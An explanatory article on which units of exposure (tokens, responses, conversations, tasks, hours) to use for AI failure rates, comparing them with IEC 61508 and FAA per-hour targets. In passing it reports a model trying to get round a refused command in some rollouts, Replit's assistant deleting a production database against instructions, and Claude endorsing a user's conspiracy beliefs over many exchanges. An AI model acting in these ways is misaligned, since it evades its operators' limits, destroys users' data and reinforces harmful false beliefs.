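# Choosing units of exposure for AI failure rates: queries, tasks, tokens or hours

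## What an AI failure rate is measured against

A failure rate is a count of failures divided by an amount of use. Engineers call the amount of use *exposure* and measure it in a unit that suits the machine, such as flying hours for a jet engine, miles for a car or operations for a switch. AI systems have no customary unit. Developers can divide a chatbot's failures by words written, answers given, conversations held, people served or hours run, and they publish figures in most of these units. The same failures in one month of service can come out as five in ten million or seven in a hundred, depending on the unit.

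The general engineering definition of reliability doesn't specify a unit either. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes standards for electrical equipment, defines reliability in its online dictionary as performing as required, without failure, over a given interval and under given conditions (Electropedia, *reliability*, 2015). A note to the entry allows the interval to be measured in calendar time, operating cycles or distance, as long as people state the unit clearly.

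### Failures, counts and exposure

Driverless cars show how a bare count of failures can mislead. Companies that test them in California have to report every disengagement, meaning every time a car leaves autonomous mode. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, took the 479 disengagements that four companies reported from December 2017 to November 2019 and divided each company's count by the miles its cars had driven. Waymo had the most disengagements, 224, and Zoox had 58. But Waymo's cars had driven much further, so Waymo had 0.083 disengagements per thousand miles and Zoox had 0.593, about seven times as many.

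The case also shows why a failure needs a definition before counting starts. Disengagements per mile are poor evidence about collisions per mile, because a disengagement is not a crash and, as Pan and colleagues point out, the count misses dangerous driving in which nobody took over from the car. For AI agents, which take many actions and use outside software to complete a task, Pan and colleagues suggest measuring exposure in hours of task work or calls to software tools. Collections of AI incident reports mostly lack any such figure, so they help in classifying causes but not in calculating rates.

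Even a proper failure rate holds only for the mix of use it was measured on. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that agents have no fixed distribution of demands over which to average a failure rate, and that the classical formula would need assumptions the field has not agreed on. This is a serious objection to giving a model a single, general failure rate. It has less force against a rate for one service over one month, where the mix is whatever people asked for during that month, though that rate may not hold the next month if customers ask for different things.

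### From tokens to user-weeks

The smallest unit in use is the *token*, the chunk of text, often a word or part of one, that a language model produces at each step. Some failures occur in single tokens. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes an August 2025 misconfiguration on some of the company's servers that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so people who had asked a question in English could find Thai script in the middle of the answer. Most failures, such as bad advice about a refund, lie in the answer as a whole, and for these the token count measures only how much text the system wrote.

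The next two units are the *factual claim*, a single checkable statement, and the *response*, one output of a model to one query. Error rates per claim are usually far lower than rates per response because, as OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* explains, most responses contain many claims. The two units can also rank models differently. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from August 2025, o3 got 12.7% of its claims wrong, and 22.0% of its responses contained at least one major wrong claim. For GPT-4o the figures were 12.9% and 20.6%, so o3 was very slightly better by claim and slightly worse by response. o3 also put more claims into each response, averaging 7.7 correct ones against GPT-4o's 6.8, which gave each response more chances to include a wrong one.

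Those figures imply that o3 made roughly one wrong claim per response, yet only 22% of its responses failed. Many of the wrong claims must have been minor, or several must have been in the same response, or both. The unit also changes how large an improvement appears. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that, on prompts where users had flagged factual errors, GPT-5.4's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and its full responses were 18% less likely to contain any error.

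A *conversation* is a series of queries and responses that share a context. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied that model, forecasts about 8.6 violations of the company's harassment policy per 100,000 "conversation turns". This is a rate per response rather than per conversation, because OpenAI took past conversations, had the new model write a new final assistant turn for each, and graded the result.

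Agents need two more units. A *step* is one action or model call, such as opening a file or running a command. A *task* is a bounded piece of work with a defined start, end and test of success, and it may take one step or hundreds. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of resolving a billing dispute, which can take several exchanges. The assessor has to decide what ends the task, what to clear from the system's memory before the next one, and whether handing the customer to a human counts as success. Assessors who decide differently will get different exposures from the same log.

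Developers often use several of these units at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the share of responses with any factual error, the number of misbehaviour flags across more than 54,000 coding tasks, and results per rollout, which is one complete run of an agent at a task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to get round a refused command in 5% of rollouts. Each unit suits its own test, but a 5% failure rate per rollout would be quite different in severity from a 5% failure rate per response.

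The largest units are defined by person, such as the *user-week*, which is one person's use over one week. A rate per user-week is usually the share of users who met at least one failure that week. A fault that affects few requests can affect many users, because someone who sends many messages is counted after a single failure. In another of the bugs that Anthropic described, the system sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server. The bug affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, while about 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's coding tool, had at least one message misrouted. These figures cover different populations and periods, so neither can be converted into the other. Some users were affected much more than others, because follow-ups to a misrouted request tended to go to the same wrong server.

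### Kinds of hour

An hour has at least three meanings as a unit of exposure for AI. A *service hour* is one hour on the clock for the whole deployment, however many people are using it. A *conversation hour* is one hour of one conversation, so ten conversations running side by side for an hour make ten conversation hours and one service hour. A *human-equivalent hour* is the amount of work that takes a skilled person one hour, however long the AI takes. An agent that does an eight-hour programming job in twenty minutes has done eight human-equivalent hours of work in a third of an hour on the clock, so the two measures differ by a factor of 24.

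Failures per service hour depend on traffic. If twice as many customers use the service, the rate doubles even though the answers are no worse. The rate per conversation hour stays the same because conversation hours double too, but it depends on the pace of the conversation. Customers who type slowly add conversation hours without adding answers, which lowers the rate.

### A month of customer support

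A hypothetical company's chatbot answers customers' questions about orders and bills. In a 30-day month it holds 100,000 conversations with 50,000 users. Each conversation has 5 responses of 200 tokens each and lasts 6 minutes, and the service runs for all 720 hours of the month. That makes 500,000 responses, 100 million tokens and 10,000 conversation hours. A response fails if it gives the customer materially wrong information. Reviewers find 50 failed responses in 40 conversations with 30 users.

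| Unit of exposure | Exposure in the month | Failures counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 100,000,000 | 50 failed responses | 5 in 10 million |
| Response | 500,000 | 50 failed responses | 1 in 10,000 |
| Conversation | 100,000 | 40 conversations with a failed response | 4 in 10,000 |
| User-month | 50,000 | 30 users with a failed response | 6 in 10,000 |
| Conversation hour | 10,000 | 50 failed responses | 0.005 per hour |
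| Service hour | 720 | 50 failed responses | 0.07 per hour |

The rate per response, 10 in 100,000, is a realistic size. It is close to the 8.6 in 100,000 that OpenAI forecast for harassment, although wrong billing advice is a different kind of failure.

Some rows of the table differ in their failure count as well as their exposure. If the 50 failures had fallen at random among the 500,000 responses, almost every one would have been in a different conversation. With 5 responses per conversation, that would give about 5 failed conversations in 10,000. The month had 4 in 10,000 because some conversations contained more than one failure, as can happen when a misunderstanding early in a chat spoils several answers. Failures that cluster in this way provide less information than the same number of independent failures.

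The row for users has a similar problem. Dividing the monthly rate of 6 in 10,000 by four doesn't give a weekly rate, because a user may be active in only one week of the month, or may meet failures in two different weeks and be counted in both. To get a weekly rate, the company would have to count the users and the affected users from the logs for each week.

The table omits human-equivalent hours because the logs do not contain them, and calculating them requires an outside estimate of how long a person would take. If a trained support worker would need 12 minutes for the conversation that the chatbot finishes in 6, the month's conversations amount to 20,000 human-equivalent hours, and the 50 failures come to 0.0025 per hour. An estimate of 24 minutes would halve that rate without any change in the chatbot.

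### Independent trials and constant rates

To predict anything from these rates one needs a model of how failures arise, and two simple ones do most of the work.

The *independent-trial model* treats use as a series of trials, each of which fails with the same probability *p* regardless of how the others turn out. The expected number of failures in *n* trials is *np*, and the probability of no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 in 10,000 per response, then 1,000 responses contain 0.1 failures on average, and about 90% of batches of that size contain none. The model suits *demands*, which are countable occasions when someone calls on the system to perform its function.

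Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) build on this model in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. They define a language model's reliability as the probability that it completes a given number of future tasks without a failure. They assume tasks are independent only where each one starts in a fresh session with no memory of earlier ones, and they accept that long conversations and agents' workflows break this assumption because earlier events affect later ones. The responses in a support chat also share a context, so a whole conversation is a better trial than a single response, though still an imperfect one, since the 40 failed conversations came from only 30 users.

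The *constant-rate model* treats the system as running continuously rather than in separate trials. Failures occur at an average rate of λ (lambda) per hour, which is the same in every hour, however long ago the last failure occurred. Over *t* hours, the expected number of failures is λ*t*, and the chance of none is *e* raised to the power −λ*t*, where *e* is about 2.718. At 0.07 failures per service hour, a 24-hour day has about 1.7 failures on average, and about 19% of days have none. A constant hourly rate looks doubtful for the support service, because most customers are asleep at three in the morning, so there are few conversations then. The rate per conversation hour would probably be steadier.

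Zhao bases the choice between the models on whether a system operates on demand or continuously. An on-demand system acts when a demand arrives, so its natural measure is the probability of failure per demand. A continuously operating system stays active in controlling a process, so it is measured by how often it fails over time, or by its probability of running for a stated interval without failing. Engineering standards make a similar distinction when they set targets per demand and per hour. Language-model services can be measured either way. Zhao lists failure probabilities per task or conversation as possible measures for them, along with event rates per response, token or hour.

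Zhao warns that such measures are not interchangeable. Converting one to the other requires knowing how much the system is used, which neither rate includes. The support service gives about 694 responses per service hour, so 1 failure in 10,000 responses equals about 0.07 failures an hour, but the 694 depends on how many customers use the service. The two rates can give very different impressions of a system that rarely receives a demand. An emergency shutdown system that nobody needs will run for a million hours without a recorded failure, and it may still fail the first time somebody needs it.

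## How engineering states targets per hour and per demand

Industrial safety engineers set separate targets for equipment that acts only when something goes wrong and equipment that works all the time. Their main standard, the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61508, covers electrical and electronic systems that protect people from dangerous machinery and processes. In the standard, a *safety function* is a single protective job, such as opening a relief valve when tank pressure gets too high, and a *dangerous failure* leaves the function unable to do that job. Aviation regulators state their targets per flight hour, even for equipment that matters for only a few minutes of the flight.

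### The bands in IEC 61508

The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Each level has a band of failure rates, and the unit depends on how often the function has to act. If it acts once a year or less, it is in *low-demand mode*, and its target is a *probability of failure on demand* (PFD), the average chance that it fails when a demand arrives. If demands come more often than once a year, it is in *high-demand mode*. A function that keeps a process safe as part of normal operation, without waiting for a demand, is in *continuous mode*. High-demand and continuous functions have a target for *dangerous failures per hour* (PFH). *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* reproduces both sets of bands from the 2010 edition:

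| Safety integrity level | PFD, for functions needed at most once a year | PFH, for functions needed more often or continuously |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to under 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to under 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to under 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to under 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to under 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to under 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to under 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to under 10⁻⁵ |

The upper end of each band is the requirement, so a SIL 1 function must fail on fewer than 1 in 10 demands, or less than once in 100,000 hours. Under the standard, engineers cannot claim a rate below the lower end of the SIL 4 band, which is one dangerous failure in 100,000 demands or in a billion hours. Few systems run for close to a billion hours, so a SIL 4 frequency is nearly always a prediction rather than a count.

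Every figure in the hourly column is 10,000 times smaller than the one beside it, so at all four levels the two columns allow the same number of accidents when a demand arrives once every 10,000 hours. At SIL 2, for example, the PFD must be below 1 in 100. If demands come 10,000 hours apart and the system fails on 1 in 100 of them, there is one failure per million hours, which is also the hourly limit for SIL 2. An interval of 10,000 hours is about 14 months, close to the once-a-year demand rate that separates the two modes.

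Away from that line, they differ greatly. If each demand were an independent chance to fail, a PFD of 1 in 100 with a demand every hour would mean a failure about every 100 hours. A SIL quoted without its mode therefore doesn't give a failure rate.

### How a hidden fault breaks the multiplication

In low-demand mode, engineers multiply the demand rate by the PFD to calculate the accident rate. King's *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode* uses an example from the process industries to show where this calculation stops working. A protective function suffers a dangerous fault 0.04 times a year, or once in 25 years, and staff test it once a year. The fault is hidden; for example, a relief valve that has seized shut looks like a working one until somebody tests it or the pressure rises.

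On average a fault appears midway between two tests, so it stays hidden for about half a year. At 0.04 faults a year, the function is out of order 2% of the time, so the PFD, the probability that the function is broken when a demand arrives at a random moment, is 2%. The PFD is roughly λ*T*/2, where λ is the rate of dangerous faults and *T* is the time between tests.

If the plant places 0.1 demands a year on the function, the hazard occurs 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 times a year, or once in 500 years. If it places 100 demands a year, the same calculation gives 2 hazards a year, which is impossible because the hazard can only occur when the function is broken, and the function breaks once in 25 years.

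The multiplication is wrong because it treats the 100 demands as separate chances to fail, when the failures would come in runs. The function meets every demand until it breaks, then would miss every demand until the next test, which at this demand rate means about 50 in half a year. Multiplying 0.04 faults a year by 50 missed demands gives the 2 events a year. But the first missed demand causes the accident and reveals the fault, so the other 49 never happen. That first one arrives within about four days of the fault, long before the annual test.

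King gives a corrected formula, which he takes from the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz. If *D* is the number of demands a year, the hazard occurs λ(1 − *e*^(−*DT*/2)) times a year. The part in brackets is approximately the chance that a demand finds the fault before a test does. The formula applies to a function with no duplicate parts. For King's function it gives these results:

| Demands a year | Hazardous events a year, by multiplying | Hazardous events a year, by the formula |
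|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.00195 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.0397 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.04 |

When demands are frequent, the formula levels off at 0.04 a year, the function's own failure rate. Almost every fault then leads to an accident, so only the number of faults matters and extra demands make no difference. This is why engineers use the hourly measure in this case. King's function has 4.6 dangerous failures per million hours, which puts it in SIL 1, as does its PFD of 0.02.

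The wrong calculation can cost money. In an oil and gas project that King describes, a safety function protected a vessel from too much gas pressure. The engineers had expected few demands, but the operating staff estimated about 22 a year. The target was no more than one explosion in a million years, and because of two backup relief devices and one other factor, only 1 in 50,000 failures of the function would lead to an explosion. The function could therefore fail up to 0.05 times a year, or 5.7 times in a million hours, which is SIL 1. Calculating the failure rate as 22 demands a year multiplied by the PFD would instead have required a PFD of 0.0023, which is SIL 2, and a more expensive system than the target required. In five sets of process-industry functions for which King collected figures, between 1% and 10% of the functions were in high-demand mode.

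### Failures that start with the demand

Multiplying would have been correct if the function had failed independently on 2% of demands, like a valve that sticks one time in 50 and works the next time. With 100 demands a year, such a valve would fail about twice a year. The standard's definition of PFD includes hidden faults that have built up since the last test and failures caused by the demand. The λ*T*/2 calculation covers only the hidden faults.

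Software often fails only when a demand arrives, because a program that mishandles certain inputs is in working order while it waits for one. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* starts from a textbook by Marvin Rausand that defines the probability of failure on demand (PFD) as the share of time during which a function is unable to work. By that definition, software that restarts between well-spaced demands has a PFD of zero, however often it gives a wrong result. The chapter concludes that software's failure probability per demand is not strictly comparable with the standard's PFD.

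This conclusion seems too strong, because the standard explicitly counts failures caused by demands. But it is a good reason to check what kind of failure a PFD measures before reusing the number. A chatbot's wrong answer usually resembles the sticking valve more than the seized one. The hourly measure, PFH, avoids this ambiguity because it is the same quantity as λ in the constant-rate model.

The chapter also defends giving software a failure probability against the objection that software failures involve no chance. IEC 61508 classes every software failure as *systematic*, meaning that it is caused by a design flaw rather than random wear. An ordinary program that fails on some input will fail on it every time, but which inputs arrive and when is a matter of chance, so the failures are random in time.

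### Why the line is at once a year

The dividing line at one demand a year is arbitrary in the sense that nothing in King's formula changes there. The line also ignores the test interval, while the error from multiplying depends on *D* times *T*, the number of demands that arrive between tests. For King's function, which staff test annually, multiplying overstates the accidents by about 27% at one demand a year. If staff tested it monthly, the overstatement would be the same at 12 demands a year, a rate that the standard puts well inside high-demand mode. King also observes that longer test intervals push a function towards high-demand behaviour.

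Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025) note in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* that the first edition of the standard, from 1998, also put a function in high-demand mode if its demands came more than twice as often as its tests. For a function tested annually, this means more than two demands a year. In King's example, the multiplication gives 0.04 events a year at two demands a year, which equals the function's own failure rate. At higher demand rates, it gives more events than the function has failures, which is impossible. The calculation therefore provides a reason for the old condition but not for the once-a-year limit.

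The line also matters in practice, because the same function with the same accident target can be SIL 1, 2 or 3 depending on the measure and the number of demands. Lundteigen and colleagues discuss IEC 61511, the process industry's version of the standard, which lets engineers use either PFD or PFH for a high-demand function and gives no guidance on choosing. Their case study is a system for burning off unwanted gas, with a safety function and a mechanical backup that fails about 1 time in 100. The target is at most one accident in 10,000 years. At two demands a year, the function needs a PFD of 0.005 (SIL 2), and at 20 demands a year it needs 0.0005 (SIL 3). If engineers use PFH instead, the function may fail once in 100 years, or 1.1 times in a million hours, which is SIL 1 at any demand rate.

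Using the PFD would also require frequent testing. Lundteigen and colleagues calculate 3.6 tests a year at two demands a year and about 36 at 20, and frequent tests wear out the equipment. They suggest giving credit for the demands that the function meets, since each one shows that it works. The mode alone can also affect the design. Under IEC 61511, a SIL 2 function must keep working after any single hardware fault in high-demand mode, but not in low-demand mode. A plant whose demands rise slightly above one a year may therefore have to install duplicate parts.

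The best argument for the line is that it is simple and falls near the demand rate at which the two columns allow the same number of accidents. It works reasonably well for equipment that is tested annually. For other equipment, engineers need to know the demand rate and the test interval as well as the SIL.

### One in a billion per flight hour

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new airliners. Its advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (AC 25.1309-1B, 2024) describes one acceptable way for manufacturers to show that an airliner's systems are safe enough. It grades *failure conditions*, which are dangerous states of the aircraft that one or more faults can cause, by severity. The highest acceptable probability per flight hour is about 1 in 1,000 for a minor condition, 1 in 100,000 for a major one, 1 in 10 million for a hazardous one, and 1 in a billion for a catastrophic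 one, which would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft.

The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one in a million flight hours and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. They concluded that all such faults together should cause less than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Adding up the probability of every possible fault was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, or one in a billion per flight hour. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982.

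The figure is therefore a limit for one failure condition, and an aircraft with 100 conditions at the limit would have a combined rate of one in 10 million per hour. The FAA doesn't treat the limit as a target for the accident rate or as sufficient evidence of safety. It also requires that no single fault can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the fault is. Because data on component failures are imprecise, the FAA may accept a calculated probability up to three times the limit.

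Manufacturers calculate the probability in advance from the failure rates of components. The FAA defines it as the number of times the condition should occur over the whole life of every aircraft of the type, divided by all the hours those aircraft will fly. In practice this takes four steps:

1. Estimate the average flight, including its length and how long it spends in each phase, such as take-off and cruise.
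2. Work out the probability of the failure condition on one such flight, including any faults that could already be present and undetected.
3. Average this probability over many flights, because an undetected fault becomes more likely with every flight since the last check.
4. Divide the average probability per flight by the average length of a flight in hours.

An example in the circular combines a fault that may appear during a flight with one that can lie hidden for 1,000 hours between checks. The first has a probability of 2.5 in 10 million per flight, and the second has a probability of 4 in 1,000 of being present by the end of the 1,000 hours. Multiplying the two gives 1 in a billion per flight, and dividing by the average flight length of 2.5 hours gives 0.4 in a billion per flight hour, which is within the limit. The FAA would still reject the design, because it sets a separate limit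 of 1 in 1,000 on the probability of a hidden fault that leaves the aircraft one fault away from catastrophe.

The circular's third-step formula for hidden faults contains a mistake. MathPages' *Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B*, whose author helped revise the aviation industry's safety assessment handbook, points out that the formula divides one flight's probability by the number of flights without first adding up the probabilities for all of them. The accompanying text correctly tells manufacturers to add them up.

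### A fault that matters only at landing

Dividing by flight length makes sense for a fault that can cause an accident at any moment, because doubling the flight length about doubles the probability of an accident. But a fault that matters only at landing can cause harm only once per flight, however long the flight is. Suppose such a fault causes a catastrophe in 1 in 100 million landings. On an aircraft whose flights average ten hours, dividing by ten gives 1 in a billion per flight hour, which meets the limit. On an aircraft with one-hour flights, the same fault gives 10 in a billion per flight hour, ten times the limit.

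MathPages' *Normalized Average Probability* defends this result. In its account, the limit is meant to keep the chance that any one failure condition causes a catastrophe below 1 in 100 over 10 million flight hours. Aircraft on ten-hour flights land a million times in those hours, so the example fault has a 1 in 100 chance of causing an accident. Aircraft on one-hour flights land 10 million times, which raises the chance to about 1 in 10. Airliners cruise at similar speeds, so a limit per hour is also roughly a limit per mile, and a passenger on a short-haul aircraft should be no more likely to die per mile than one on a long-haul aircraft.

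The FAA recommends a different calculation for a failure condition that matters only in one phase of flight. Its 2024 circular advises manufacturers to divide the probability per flight by one hour, whatever the length of the flight. The example fault then comes to 10 in a billion per flight hour on both aircraft and exceeds the limit on both. The FAA argues that the risk should be acceptable in the conditions where it arises, not averaged over hours of cruising when the fault is harmless. MathPages objects that this defeats the purpose of a limit per hour, and reports that European guidance still divides by the average length of the flight.

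| Average flight | Catastrophes per landing | Dividing by average flight length | Dividing by one hour, as the FAA advises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a billion per flight hour: meets the limit | 10 in a billion per flight hour: misses the limit |
| 1 hour | 1 in 100 million | 10 in a billion per flight hour: misses the limit | 10 in a billion per flight hour: misses the limit |

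The disagreement is about whether to hold risk equal per landing or per hour flown. The FAA's method allows the same risk at each landing, so a short-haul fleet may have ten times as many of these accidents per hour as a long-haul fleet. Dividing by flight length allows the same number of accidents per hour, so a long-haul passenger may face ten times the risk at each landing that a short-haul passenger does. The FAA's method seems better for judging the landing equipment, because a longer flight doesn't make the equipment perform worse. Dividing by flight length is better for comparing the total harm from two fleets that fly the same number of hours.

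Engineers can also state the rate of such a failure per event instead of converting it to an hourly rate. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *CS-25 Amendment 24* notes, in the definitions for its flight-control rules, that the rate is typically given per flight, per take-off or per landing when a failure is tied to something that happens once a flight. The definition doesn't specify how to compare that rate with an hourly limit.

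### Comparing a SIL with the aviation figure

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* includes a table of safety targets from other industries as background for its own measures of AI agents. The table lists SIL 4 as a dangerous failure probability below 10⁻⁵ and the FAA's target as one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. It gives no unit for the SIL 4 figure and no conversion between the two.

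The table's SIL 4 figure is also ten times too strict. The table requires a PFD below 10⁻⁵, but the standard requires only a PFD below 10⁻⁴ and does not allow claims below 10⁻⁵.

Even with the correct figure, the comparison with aviation depends on how often demands arrive. At one demand in 10,000 hours, a PFD of 10⁻⁴ allows one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, a rate ten times the FAA's limit for a catastrophic condition. At one demand an hour, if each demand is a fresh chance to fail, it allows one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours, which is 100,000 times the FAA's limit and too frequent even for SIL 1 in the hourly column.

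## Choosing the unit and writing it into the reliability claim

Aviation regulators and IEC 61508 each set units for a whole industry. Someone who sets a target for an AI service usually has to choose a unit for that service alone, as software engineers have long done. *An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering* (Musa and Williams, 2014) defines reliability over either time or *natural units*, which are countable pieces of a program's work such as telephone calls, transactions or queries. It gives the example of a call-forwarding service with a target of 200 failures per million calls. It allows 100 of those for the telephone network, the hardware and the operating system, which leaves 100 for the new software. This subtraction works only because failures are counted per call for every part.

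The right unit also depends on who wants the figure. Shape of Code's *the units of measurement for software reliability* (2024) suggests using documents edited as the unit for word processor users and millions of lines translated for compiler users. A manager may care more about the chance of losing a given sum of money.

### Five tests for a unit

Few units pass all of these tests, but each failure is a known weakness that the assessor can report.

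1. The harm arises once per unit. If a wrong refund amount misleads a customer, it hardly matters whether the chatbot states it once or three times, so the conversation is a better unit than the response.
2. Two assessors count it alike. Given the same log, they find the same number of units and the same number of failures.
3. The system cannot inflate it. An agent that splits its work into more steps lowers its failures per step without getting any better.
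4. It stays stable as use changes. The rate should not move merely because customers write longer messages or visit at different hours.
5. Outcomes in different units are nearly independent. Failures that cluster, as some did in the support service, provide less evidence.

The tests often conflict. Tokens are easy to count, but they fail the first test for most kinds of harm. In the support service, users are probably more independent of one another than conversations are, but the rate per user rises when each of them uses the service more.

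Assessors can measure their disagreement in the same unit as the failure rate. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) reports disagreements between labels per thousand conversations. Because harmful conversations are rare, the evaluation used 200 conversations that a filter had flagged and 1,000 that it had not for each category of harm. It then weighted the results to match real traffic, where, for example, 0.88% of conversations involved harassment. If two labellers disagreed about 10 conversations in a thousand when only 9 in a thousand contained harassment, the measured rate could depend heavily on who did the labelling.

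Written rules can reduce disagreement among labellers. The labelling instructions in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) require labellers to record one primary failure for each bad session with an AI agent, however many things went wrong. Labellers must also describe what the agent did, such as modifying the wrong file, rather than guess at what it failed to understand.

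### Units for four kinds of system

| System | Suitable unit | What the rate hides |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that screens requests | One request, judged with the conversation so far | Harm spread over several requests that look innocent |
| Chatbot that gives advice | One conversation about one problem | Harm to one person over many conversations |
| Coding agent | One task | The severity of failures, and damage on the way to a correct result |
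| Always-on monitoring agent | One hour for outages and false alarms, one incident for misses | How long each outage lasts, and incidents that nobody discovers |

Requests are easy to count for a screening classifier, which makes one decision per request, but the assessor still has to decide how much of the conversation each request includes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a system for blocking harmful use of a model. Its developers switched to classifiers that read each response in the context of the full conversation, because earlier ones that examined outputs in isolation had vulnerabilities. The system refuses 0.05% of production traffic. Some of those refusals are presumably correct, so the wrongful refusal rate is at most 0.05%. This figure doesn't measure how many harmful requests got through. To measure that, the company needs a separate rate with only harmful requests in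 the denominator. Even that rate is a poor guide to whether an attacker will eventually succeed, because attackers can keep trying.

For a chatbot that gives advice, single responses can look fine even when the conversation is going badly. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) describes a test of a sales chatbot. The testers cut 21 exemplary conversations at a total of 50 points and compared the chatbot's next reply with the original. The chatbot won 19 comparisons, lost 19 and tied 12. Over whole conversations it did badly because of when and how often it acted, which a failure rate per response would not have shown.

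A coding agent's customers want finished tasks, but a plain success rate treats all failures alike. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* objects that such a rate lumps harmless formatting errors together with deleted files, and cites Replit's AI assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. The paper keeps safety violations out of its overall reliability score because an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. Zhao adds that assessors should count unacceptable side effects even when the final answer looks correct. A company should therefore report serious violations per task as well as failed tasks per task. It should also record how long the tasks are, because if programmers switch from giving the agent ten-minute jobs to day-long ones, failures per task will probably rise even if the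 agent has improved.

A monitoring agent needs two units. Hours suit its false alarms and outages because it runs continuously, but staff should measure misses per incident, since the agent has nothing to miss in a quiet hour. Those incidents should include tests that staff plant, because real incidents that nobody notices never enter the count. Hours are also far from independent, because an agent that has crashed misses everything until somebody restarts it. Staff should therefore count each outage once and record its length. In an example from Musa and Williams, a system that fails 0.1 times an hour and takes half an hour to restore is down for half an hour in every ten, so it is available 95% of the time.

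### Shares of users and shares of messages

The table lists the user as something a chatbot's conversation rate hides. Companies can't recover the share of users affected by multiplying the share of messages by a standard factor. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates in both units for three kinds of distress:

| Signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | First share divided by second |
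|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 7 |
| Suicidal planning or thoughts | 0.15% | 0.05% | 3 |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 5 |

If both shares cover the same week, the last column equals the average messages per user divided by the average flagged messages per affected user. If the average user sent 30 messages a week, affected users would average about 4 flagged messages for psychosis or mania, 6 for emotional reliance and 10 for suicide. The factor therefore depends on how much everyone uses ChatGPT and how often affected people return to the subject, and both can change.

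The factor of 7 could be anything from about 4 to 15, because the 0.01% is rounded. The suicide figure for users covers explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the figure for messages covers explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The broader definition adds messages, so using the same definition for both would probably give a factor above 3. Adding the three user figures together would count some people more than once, because they show more than one kind of distress.

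All six percentages measure how common conditions are in users, not how often ChatGPT fails. In engineering terms they are closer to demand rates, since they estimate how often ChatGPT faces a situation it needs to handle well. A failure rate also requires the share of those situations that it handles badly. OpenAI estimates that this share fell by 65% to 80% after an update, but doesn't give its level in real traffic. On a test of more than 1,000 conversations about self-harm and suicide, the updated model complied with the company's guidelines 91% of the time. The remaining 9% can't be multiplied by the 0.05% of messages to get a failure rate, because the company chose the test conversations for their difficulty. Clinicians who graded responses for the company agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

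Rare events are also hard to count. A detector that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 ordinary messages would produce the 0.01% figure for psychosis or mania even if no message showed either. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) had an AI model label messages from people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Two of the researchers read the flagged messages and confirmed 69 of 81 for suicidal thoughts but only 82 of 133 for violent thoughts.

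### Harm that builds up over many messages

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used the conversation as their unit. They studied 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service. AI models rated each one's potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, from none to severe. Severe potential to distort beliefs, which includes confirming a user's delusions, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Anthropic puts severe potential at about 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

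The conversation is a better unit for this harm than the response. Sharma and colleagues describe a pattern in which Claude endorsed a user's belief in a conspiracy over 30 to 50 exchanges or more, while the story grew more elaborate. An assessor who saw those replies one at a time might pass many of them. Most of the groups of conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs escalated this way.

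These are rates of potential harm. Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations. The researchers think this figure understates the problem, because people who act on bad advice may never return to say so.

They also examined each conversation without following users from one to the next. They calculate that at 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 conversations a day with severe potential to distort beliefs. These could involve nearly 76,000 people, or a much smaller group who each had several. A per-user rate would distinguish between those cases. Following users could also reveal a belief that grows over several individually mild conversations, and whether the person later acted on it.

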